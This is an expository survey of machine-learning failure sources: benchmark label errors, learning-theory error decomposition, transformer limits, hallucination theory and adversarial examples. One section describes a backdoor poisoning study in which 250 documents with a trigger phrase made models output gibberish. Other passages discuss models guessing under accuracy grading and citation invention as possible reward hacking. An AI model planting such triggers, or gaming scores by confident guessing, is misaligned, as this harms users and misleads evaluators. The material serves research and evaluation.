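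Correcting labels in the ImageNet test set hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. On the 2.9 percent of pictures whose labels were corrected, however, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from 34th to 1st. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, which raised their scores under the original labels. If such pictures had made up 9 percent of the test set, ResNet-18 would have overtaken ResNet-50, a larger version of the same design.

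Some recent benchmarks have far higher error rates. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports errors in 52.8 and 62.8 percent of the examples in two benchmarks that test how well models turn questions into database queries. On a sample from one benchmark, the model rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

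### What cleaned benchmarks found

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which language models already scored highly. They inspected every question where at least one of several models disagreed with the benchmark's answer, then corrected the answer or removed the question. One arithmetic problem, for example, gave the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end. For most of the benchmarks, label errors and badly written questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

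Developers had attributed the last few percent of failures on a test to bad labels and moved on to harder tests. Bad labels explained only some of these failures, so developers overlooked real mistakes by the models. For example, one question described a person who stirred coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink". Most models available in early 2025 answered that the pen, rather than the coffee, was full of ink.

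In physics, cleaning benchmarks made models look much better. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from six benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, rose from 47.3 percent on 202 questions to 78.7 percent on the 116 that remained after cleaning. The model earned credit for the equivalent of between 90 and 96 questions in both cases, so nearly all of the increase came from removing questions. The reliability of the higher score therefore depends on whether the right questions were removed.

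The selection of questions for review also favoured the model. On four of the benchmarks, including this one, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, so flawed questions stayed in the benchmarks if the model had matched the official answer at least once. Even so, on the three benchmarks from public sources, the reviewers attributed only 4 of 152 apparent failures to the model.

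Many of the other failures were code defects in the scoring programs. On the PHYBench benchmark, the program gave no credit for an answer of *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was written in the equivalent form √6*P*/18. After the physicists' corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last to first among three models on PHYBench, though all three then scored within 3 percentage points of each other.

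Reviewing only the questions that models get wrong saves a lot of work, but it misses any error in the answer key that all the models also make. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) suggests also having people check a random sample of unflagged examples to estimate how many errors remain.

### Poisoning a language model

An attacker can add harmful examples to training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many such examples an attack needs. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

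With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 documents did not work reliably. The 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the largest model, which trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker therefore may not need to control a fixed share of the data, which would be much harder to do for a large model.

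The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary held-out set would not have revealed the attack. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, however, and the experiment did not show whether so few documents could teach a more complicated one or affect much larger models.

### Finding the deficient data

Developers seldom know in advance which data are at fault. A learning curve shows how the error rate changes as the training set grows. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 8 percent of people after training on 10,000 pictures, 5 percent after 40,000 and 3.5 percent after 160,000. The first fourfold increase in pictures reduces the error rate by 3 points, and the second reduces it by half as much. If this pattern continues, the next fourfold increase, to 640,000 pictures, should reduce the rate to 2.75 percent, and further increases should bring it closer to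 2 percent.

The predicted floor of 2 percent may be a limit of the network. It may also come from the data. If the same labellers skip people under umbrellas in every new batch, the added pictures will contain the same labelling error. A flat curve therefore shows only that more data of the same kind will not help.

Data ablation means removing part of the training data and retraining to see what changes. Developers can also add data, but they need to compare the result with adding the same amount of ordinary data. If 2,000 extra pictures of snow reduce the number of objects a detector misses in snow, and 2,000 extra ordinary pictures do not, the training data had too few pictures of snow rather than too few pictures overall. Each trial requires a full training run, so testing 80,000 pictures by removing them one at a time is impractical.

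Influence estimates approximate the result of removing an example without retraining. If *z* is one of *n* training examples, removing it shifts the weights by about

*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*)/*n*,

where ∇ℓ(*z*) is the slope of the loss on that example and *H* describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. Developers can then calculate how this shift would change the loss on a case that the model got wrong.

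A simple example is a model with one weight that predicts the average of its training values. If 100 values average 10 and one of them is 20, the formula with squared error estimates that removing that value would change the prediction by (10 − 20)/100, or −0.1. The exact change is −0.101. The estimate is much less reliable for a deep network, where *H* is too large to compute exactly and the loss has a more complicated shape. It can also miss a fault that many examples share. If 500 pictures lack rectangles around umbrellas, removing any one of them barely changes the model's predictions.

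Comparing error rates across subgroups can reveal cases missing from the training data without any retraining. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes models trained on four collections of adult chest X-rays to detect enlarged hearts, then tested on healthy children. Among children under 11, the models raised more false alarms the younger the patient was, whichever collection they had been trained on. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) reports that children make up about 22 percent of the US population but less than 2 percent of public medical imaging datasets.

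This check works only if somebody has recorded the relevant characteristic. Harkness and colleagues could not measure the effect of age in COVIDx because its scans came without patient information.

### Requirements for data

Engineers can verify data against written requirements even when they cannot specify the model's answers. Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* summarises a system that Google uses for this. A schema lists the fields that must be present and the values each may take, and a program checks every new batch against it.

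The system's designers give an example from a real failure at Google, in which a program that fetched data began to return −1, an error code, for some records. The field accepted any whole number, so −1 looked valid. The records became the next day's training data, and the model learned −1 as a normal value. The original fault was in the code, but fixing the code would not have removed the bad records.

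To catch such cases, Google also compares the training data with the data the model receives in use. The program calculates how much each value's share has changed and alerts engineers if the largest change exceeds a limit. For example, if the limit is 1 percentage point and −1 rises from 0.1 to 4 percent of a field's values, the alert lists −1 as the cause.

Requirements can also cover the meaning of labels. *Machine Learning with Requirements* discusses a collection of road videos with 243 logical rules. One rule is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Some of the labels broke the rules, for example by marking a vehicle as both approaching and moving away. A program can find every such contradiction but cannot determine which of the two labels is wrong.

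A coverage rule could have exposed the Covid-19 problem before training. If the developers had required the same mix of ages in every class and recorded each patient's age, counting the patients of each age in each class would have shown the violation. A schema that checked only the size of each scan and the spelling of its label would have passed the whole collection.

Validation checks whether a requirement suits the intended use. COVIDx includes 4,305 pneumonia scans from a contest in which programs had to locate cloudy areas in the lungs. Harkness and colleagues traced these scans to their original labels and found that only 264 were labelled "pneumonia". The others were labelled with conditions such as fluid around the lungs, which can look similar. The contest's broad label was adequate for locating cloudy areas, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know which disease is causing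 them.

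## Algorithmic limits

Algorithmic limits remain even when the code is correct and the data are adequate. They come either from the model class, which is the set of functions a network can compute with some choice of weights, or from a training method that fails to find the best weights. To test for such a limit, developers keep the data the same and change the network or the training method. For example, if a wider network for detecting people is trained on the same pictures and misses fewer people, the original network caused some of the misses.

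Proving that an algorithmic limit exists is harder than removing one. A flat learning curve does not prove that there is a limit, because someone must still judge whether the data are adequate. Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, makes the question more precise by dividing a model's error into parts.

### Four parts of the error

Let *R*(*f*) be the error rate of a model *f* on the population where people will use it. Let *f*\* be the best possible predictor of any kind that receives the same inputs, and *f*_F the best one in the model class. Let *f*_n be the model in the class that best fits the *n* training examples, and *f*_A the model that the training algorithm returns. Then

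*R*(*f*_A) = *R*(*f*\*) + [*R*(*f*_F) − *R*(*f*\*)] + [*R*(*f*_n) − *R*(*f*_F)] + [*R*(*f*_A) − *R*(*f*_n)].

*A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) calls the three differences, in order, approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error. *R*(*f*\*) is the irreducible error, which statisticians also call the Bayes error. If a pedestrian detector misses 3.5 percent of people, that error might divide as follows (the figures are invented).

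| Part | Misses | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 0.5% | Nothing, unless the inputs change |
| Approximation error | 1.0% | A richer model class |
| Estimation error | 1.5% | More data |
| Optimisation error | 0.5% | Longer or better training |

Approximation error and optimisation error are algorithmic limits. Estimation error depends largely on the data, although a method that learns from fewer examples would also reduce it. Nobody is to blame for irreducible error, such as failing to detect a person completely hidden behind a van.

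Reducing one part of a model's error can increase another. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that a larger model class lowers approximation error but can raise estimation error, because the model may fit chance patterns in the training set. Optimisation error can be negative in this formula, since stopping training early sometimes gives a model that does better on new cases than the one that fits the training data best.

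The boundaries between the parts depend on what counts as the input. When the network cannot measure speed from one still picture, the error is irreducible if the input is that picture, but it is approximation error if the input is the camera's whole video, because the developers chose a model class that ignores all but one frame. The formula also works best when the training examples come from the population on which the system will be used and have correct labels, because systematic labelling mistakes keep the estimation term above zero.

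In practice, developers can measure only the total error and see how it changes with more data, a larger network or longer training. Theory gives upper bounds on some components of the error, but a high upper bound does not mean that the error must be high. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that the classical trade-off between approximation and complexity suggests that learning should be impossible for some networks in practical use. The trade-off does not prove this, and very large networks can still have small errors on new data.

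### The exclusive-or example

Approximation error is easy to calculate in a small example. Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, and a monitor should warn the driver when they disagree about whether an obstacle is ahead. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the camera reports an obstacle and 0 if not, and define *x*₂ the same way for the radar. The monitor should warn when exactly one of them is 1, a rule called exclusive-or.

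A linear classifier warns when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero. Training can set *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* to any values, but they must satisfy a condition for each case.

| Camera | Radar | Warn? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | *b* ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | *w*₁ + *b* > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | *w*₂ + *b* > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | No | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, while adding the two "no" conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so a linear classifier can get at most three of the four cases right. One with *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and *b* = −0.5 gets three right and fails only when both sensors report an obstacle. If the four cases are equally common, the approximation error is 25 percent, and more correctly labelled examples cannot reduce it.

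One hidden layer with two ReLUs removes the limit:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂.

The output *y* is 1 when the sensors disagree and 0 when they agree. Training may still fail to find these weights. If the random starting weights leave both ReLUs inactive in all four cases, the slopes for their weights are zero, and the learning algorithm never changes them. Training then returns a useless monitor even though the model class contains a perfect one, so the whole shortfall is optimisation error. Restarting from other random weights may fix it.

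### Three strengths of claim

When engineers write that a model "cannot" do something, they may mean that it has been proved impossible for any program, that one architecture or training method prevents it, or that nobody has fixed the failure yet.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever end. This is the halting problem, the best-known limit on what programs can do. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a related proof by Xu and colleagues that, for any language model, there is a computable function defining the right answers that the model fails to match on at least one input. More data or a larger network would not remove this limit. But the proof guarantees only that a wrong answer exists, possibly to a question that no user would ask.

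The proof that linear classifiers cannot compute exclusive-or is just as rigorous, but it applies only to them, so developers can avoid the limit by adding a layer. An unfixed failure is even weaker evidence of an algorithmic limit, because people have observed it only in the models they tested.

A single paper can make claims of all three strengths, and they can be hard to tell apart. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) concerns transformers, the networks behind most language models, whose attention layers combine information from different tokens. It proves that a single attention layer has trouble composing functions, as in finding the employer of someone's mother. It also suggests, without proof, that transformers with many layers may have the same weakness, and reports anecdotal evidence of it in the language models of the time.

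### What fixed-depth transformers can compute

Later that year, *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proved a limit for transformers with more than one layer that read and write text from left to right, as most language models do. For any fixed *L*, such a transformer with *L* layers needs a width of at least *n*^*c* values per token, for some *c* above zero, to compose *L* functions in sequence over an input of *n* tokens. With one more layer, the task becomes exponentially easier.

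For *L* = 3, the input might contain three lists, which give each employee's manager, each manager's office and each office's city. The question is which city Ann's manager works in. To answer immediately, the transformer has to follow all three links in a single pass through its layers.

Unlike earlier limits for multi-layer transformers, this one needs no unproved assumption. However, it only describes how the required width grows with input length, so it does not set a limit for a particular product. If *c* were 0.1, for instance, an input of a million tokens would require a width of only about four, ignoring constant factors, while real models have widths in the thousands.

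When a model writes out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, the number of layers no longer limits the number of links it can follow, because each step needs only one lookup. The model writes down the name of Ann's manager, which becomes part of its input. It can then look up the manager's office, write that down, and look up the city. The same paper proves that chain of thought can make a task exponentially easier. The theorem applies only to answers given without written steps.

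What a transformer can compute depends on how much it writes. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares transformers with circuits built from simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, where some gates take a majority vote of their inputs. The table gives results for transformers that have a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows slowly with input length.

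| Written steps for *n* input tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves the middle row, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits the last row to Merrill and Sabharwal. For a million tokens, log *n* is about 20, so a few short notes add little in theory.

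Researchers are less certain which problems lie outside TC⁰. Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network is probably one of them, and *Let Me Think!* (2025) treats this as evidence that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve the problem directly. But this conclusion rests on a standard conjecture, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that proving strong lower bounds for TC⁰ remains a central open problem. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer can solve the route problem if its number of layers grows in proportion to log *n*, so the conjectured limit on fixed-depth transformers does not extend to all transformers.

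All these results concern approximation error. They establish what some choice of weights could compute, and training may not find those weights.

### Why language models hallucinate

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. In May 2025, researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026.

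They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. They show that the resulting base model will produce some falsehoods even if that text contains none.

The central step links generating statements to classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly from a set *E* of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in the set. Let *e* be the share of test statements that it misclassifies, and |*V*| the number of valid statements. The probability that the model generates an error is then at least

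2*e* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true total probability. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down.

For errors that the classifier accepts, the factor of 2 arises because the model generates each error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, but each error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test.

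The bound is almost exact for a single unknown birthday, which has one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date and misclassifies all the valid statements. These are half the test, so *e* is 0.5. Since δ is 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

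Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how common facts missing from the training text are, using the facts that occur in it only once. If 2,000 of 10,000 birthday statements concern people who appear only once, then roughly a fifth of new statements from the same source will concern people who never appeared. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Their theorem subtracts correction terms, including one called δ, from this figure. Before subtracting δ, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 percent with 100 million training statements, but only about 8 percent with a million.

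The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Das and Srivastava (2026) examine an earlier version of the framework in *Innovation*, and point out that it defines truth only by whether a statement can occur in the source. It also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, they prove that a model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, and that more data alone cannot prevent this. A real model can do better when facts follow a pattern, as with a sum it has never seen.

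Developers train the base model further, partly to make it admit uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way benchmarks are graded works against this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers who choose models by these scores will favour models that guess.

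One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 3, and abstaining scores 0, a model that is 60 percent sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. At 80 percent, its expected score is 0.2 and it should answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) reports a test of a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, the safeguard reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71 to 61 percent. In a further test, the instructions promised half credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors. On the scale with that penalty, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

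The grading argument has weaker evidence than the theorem. The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage one safeguard, but it does not show how much of the hallucination in released models results from developers pursuing such scores. *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, asks why leading models hallucinate less even as their benchmark scores rise. Other parts of training could outweigh the incentive to guess, in which case the incentive alone would not determine how often models hallucinate.

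### Data or algorithm?

The *Nature* version classes a missing birthday as estimation error, and the retraining test supports this classification. If developers add enough statements of Kalai's birthday to the training text, the model will probably give the right date, so the failure looks like a data deficiency. The model lacks the date because of the data, but it could still have answered "I don't know". Its confident false answer comes from the training objective and the grading, which developers could change without adding any birthdays to the data.

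In a small demonstration in the LessWrong post, DeepSeek's then-current model still invented dates when asked the birthday question, but answered that it did not know when the prompt explicitly offered that option. The weights and training data were the same in both cases.

Because a model can abstain, OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the work, denies that hallucinations are inevitable. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) replies that abstaining removes the false statement but leaves the task undone. Both points are right, and the specification determines which one matters. A model can meet a requirement to give no false dates by abstaining, but to meet a requirement to give the right date, it needs the data or a way to look it up.

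In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple word-sequence models on facts about films and fine-tuned language models on short biographies. The simple models' hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent as the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 percent. Repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40 percent without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations.

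The repeated examples made the models overconfident about some known facts, which increased δ and so weakened the pressure to hallucinate. They added no new facts and corrected no errors. A developer could get much the same effect by giving those examples more weight in the loss instead of repeating them. The same repair can therefore count as a change to the data or to the training method, depending on how the developer implements it.

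Guo and Li (2026) attribute hallucination to the model's limited memory. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, they assume perfect data and optimal training, and count every statement outside a known list of facts as false. The model only has to distinguish the listed facts from all other plausible statements. They prove that the most efficient use of its memory is to give some false statements the same high confidence as true ones.

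A model that must accept every true fact but may accept a share ε of false statements needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact when facts are rare among plausible statements. A false-acceptance rate of 1 percent takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 10. Each halving of the rate adds one bit per fact, so removing the last few errors takes a lot of memory. Under the decomposition, errors caused by too little memory are approximation error, and hence an algorithmic limit. An external database removes this limit because the model no longer has to store the facts in its weights.

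Invented references are harder to explain as errors about facts that a model saw only once in training. Kalai and colleagues concede that publications usually appear many times online, in reference lists and on personal pages, yet models have often made up references. They suggest that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested a different explanation, that models invent citations because training rewards it. The study used 900 questions and open models saved at several stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8 percent in base models and 56.7 percent after further training. This points to the later training, although that training also adds data. Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, the increase was not greatest where the incentive to invent citations was strongest. The models may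 have been following the instruction to cite sources, so the study does not establish that rewards caused the inventions.

### A limit that later models passed

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also describes a test in which models counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

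A language model may miscount the letters in a word because it receives tokens rather than letters. DEEPSEEK, for example, might reach it as D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues therefore attributed the failure to a poor model rather than to missing data. But DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, could count letters reliably by spelling the word one letter at a time and checking each letter.

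The LessWrong writer asked the question again in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 answered correctly without written reasoning, while DeepSeek's default model still incorrectly answered 3 unless its reasoning mode was on. Tokens make letters harder to count, but a model can learn how each token is spelled. The *Nature* article, published in April 2026, still used letter counting as its example of a poor model.

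The test used only one word, and the question had been public for months, so the newer models may have learned its answer. The result shows that, as of late 2026, this failure is no longer universal among language models that read tokens, but not that the newer models can count the letters in any word. An engineer who records such a limit should note which model failed, when, and whether it could write out its steps, so that others know when to repeat the test.

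## Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody deliberately chose or altered to make a model err, whereas most of the failures described so far were accidental. In the usual illustration, changes to a photograph of a stop sign that are too faint for people to notice make a network classify it as a yield sign. Researchers disagree about which inputs count as adversarial examples and why models are vulnerable to them.

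### Two definitions

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues for a broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Goodfellow coined the term while co-writing a paper about imperceptible changes to photographs, but he no longer thinks the change has to be small, or that there has to be an original to change. One of his examples is his photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model could only tag as "material". He judges mistakes against the right answer rather than human perception, because people misread pictures too. An input still counts if the attack fails, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100 percent.

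The narrow definition starts from an input that the model classifies correctly and allows only changes that leave the correct label the same. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) adopt it in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. They don't consider painting a yield symbol over a stop sign an attack worth studying, because they want the model to report a yield sign in that case. In practice, researchers usually limit the size of the change instead of requiring that the label stay the same, because a computer can measure size without asking anyone what the picture shows.

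Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer for an input *x*, and *O*(*x*) the true answer. The broad definition of a successful attack *x*\* requires that *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *O*(*x*\*). The size-limited definition requires that *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and that *x*\* lies within a distance ε of *x*. The size-limited definition does not use the true answer for *x*\*, so the same input can count as a failure under one definition but not the other.

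| Case for the pedestrian detector | Broad definition | Size-limited definition |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise makes it miss a woman it had found | Failure | Failure |
| An attacker finds an ordinary picture that it gets wrong and submits it unaltered | Failure | Not counted |
| A man dresses as a letterbox and it misses him | Failure | Not counted |
| A small change erases a distant person and it still reports one | Failure | Not counted |
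| A small change erases a distant person and it stops reporting one | Correct | Failure |

### Counterexamples to local robustness

Under the size-limited definition, an adversarial example is a counterexample to local robustness. A tester who fails to find one has not proved that the system is locally robust, because an attacker may find one by searching longer or with a better method.

Researchers have often concluded that a model is robust because their search for adversarial examples failed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that turned out to be less robust than their developers had reported. They describe a warning sign called hardness inversion, in which a model appears more accurate against better-informed attackers. Suppose tests show that a defended model is 60 percent accurate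 against attackers who know its weights, but 50 percent accurate against attackers who don't. The better-informed attackers could have ignored the weights and used the same attacks as the others, so the model's true accuracy against them is at most 50 percent, and the tester's search was too weak.

A common reason that defences against adversarial examples fail is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that guide an attacker's search but does not correct the model's errors. Goodfellow notes that inputs made to fool another model can still fool the defended one.

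### Threat models

Whether adversarial examples matter for validation depends on who would attack the product, what they want and what they can do. A threat model states the assumptions made about these attackers. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether the attacker needs a particular error or any error, whether the attacker knows the model's weights or can only see its outputs, and whether the defender can respond to attacks after seeing them. They also distinguish five sets of inputs an attacker might be free to use.

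| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam, or malicious software that still runs |
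| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Most research on defences assumed that an attacker makes a change of limited size to a randomly chosen input, which comes closest to the first row. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need their changes to go unnoticed and, as of 2018, found none. Someone trying to get a pirated match past copyright detection can crop the picture, because viewers don't mind. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning, and a driverless car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

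A model that resists small changes to its input may still fail on obvious ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for handwritten digits by altering only the background, which left every digit readable, and the defended model failed every time.

Defences also tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so their value depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 45 under attack. If a share *q* of inputs are attacks, the defence improves overall accuracy when 45*q* > 5(1 − *q*), or when *q* exceeds 10 percent. For one defence on ImageNet, Goodfellow puts this threshold at about 7.1 percent. The calculation assumes that all errors are equally serious and that attackers are no more likely to target the undefended model.

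An attacker who can submit any picture may not need to alter one, because they can try ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures makes this easier. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, adds that the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it.

Some adversarial examples could not occur as real inputs. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley (2021) studied models that detect network intrusions and phishing. Inputs to these models must obey rules, much as a message's length must equal the total length of its parts. Up to 82 percent of the examples from leading attack methods broke such rules. Attackers can adapt their methods to obey the rules, but Sheatsley found this far more difficult.

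An attacker who can edit single pixel values inside a car's computer may also be able to control the brakes directly, without fooling the pedestrian detector. A more realistic attacker alters an object in the street, and the alteration has to work at different distances, from different angles and in different light. A validation team should therefore test altered objects in front of the camera as well as altered image files.

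### When the true answer changes

Local robustness assumes that every picture within the chosen distance has the same true answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when this assumption is false. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the true answer doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true answer changes.

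They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and allowed each value to change by up to 0.4. This is a large change, since 0.5 is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. A program altered 100 digits to resemble a different digit, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. Forty people each classified 100 pictures, half of them unaltered. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

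The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded with 37 percent of its pictures and the researcher with 88 percent. When the limit was 0.3 instead of 0.4, the program succeeded with 21 percent and the researcher with 26 percent.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network whose developers had proved that, for 87 percent of MNIST's test pictures, it gives the correct label and keeps giving it for every change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with the people only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with them 12 percent of the time.

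A proof of local robustness can be correct and still guarantee the wrong behavior. If a permitted change turns an image of a 3 into an image of a 5, a network that still classifies it as a 3 is locally robust but mistaken. The network passes verification but fails validation. This is a specification defect, because somebody chose a distance large enough for the true answer to change.

Choosing a smaller distance only partly solves this. In a street picture with a million pixel values, erasing a distant pedestrian might change 160 of them by 0.5 each, which is a change of Euclidean length √160 × 0.5, or about 6.3. Brightening the whole picture by 0.01 is a change of length √1,000,000 × 0.01, or 10. With a limit of 8, the specification requires the detector to report a person who is no longer there, but does not cover the slightly brighter picture. A limit of 5 avoids the first mistake but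 covers even fewer harmless changes.

A better measure of the distance between pictures would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If pictures with the same correct label were always closer together than pictures with different labels, a program could classify any new picture by copying the label of the nearest labelled picture.

Training for robustness made the models more invariant. On the pictures that people had relabelled at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network agreed with the people 51 percent of the time, and one of the defended models agreed 8 percent of the time. Networks trained to withstand larger changes did worse. The experiments covered only handwritten digits, the one task on which models could then withstand such large changes. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off in photographs, where a small change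 can remove a small object.

### Why a code defect is rarely the cause

Goodfellow reports that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. This happens between models trained on different data, and even between different kinds of machine learning, such as neural networks and decision trees. Transfer suggests that programming mistakes are not the cause, because, as the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out, hastily written programs would be unlikely to share the same bug.

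A code defect can more plausibly affect the test. Goodfellow and Papernot warn that a defended model may score well only because the researcher implemented the attack badly. They helped create CleverHans, a library of standard attacks and defences, partly so that researchers would not have to rely on their own versions.

### Fragile features

One explanation places the cause in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that pictures contain patterns that predict the right answer but that a tiny change can reverse. (By "bugs" they mean quirks of a trained model, not programming mistakes.)

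Let the label *y* be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let a feature be any number *g*(*x*) computed from the picture. The feature is useful if the average of *y* × *g*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after the worst permitted change to each picture, and fragile if such changes can make it negative. For example, if some faint texture were 0.01 brighter in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs, a network could use the difference to tell cats from dogs, and a change of 0.02 would reverse the difference. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

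To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, until a network put each picture in a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each picture with that class, so to a person the training set looked full of mistakes, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

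| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures |
|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered pictures, wrong classes chosen at random | 63.3% |
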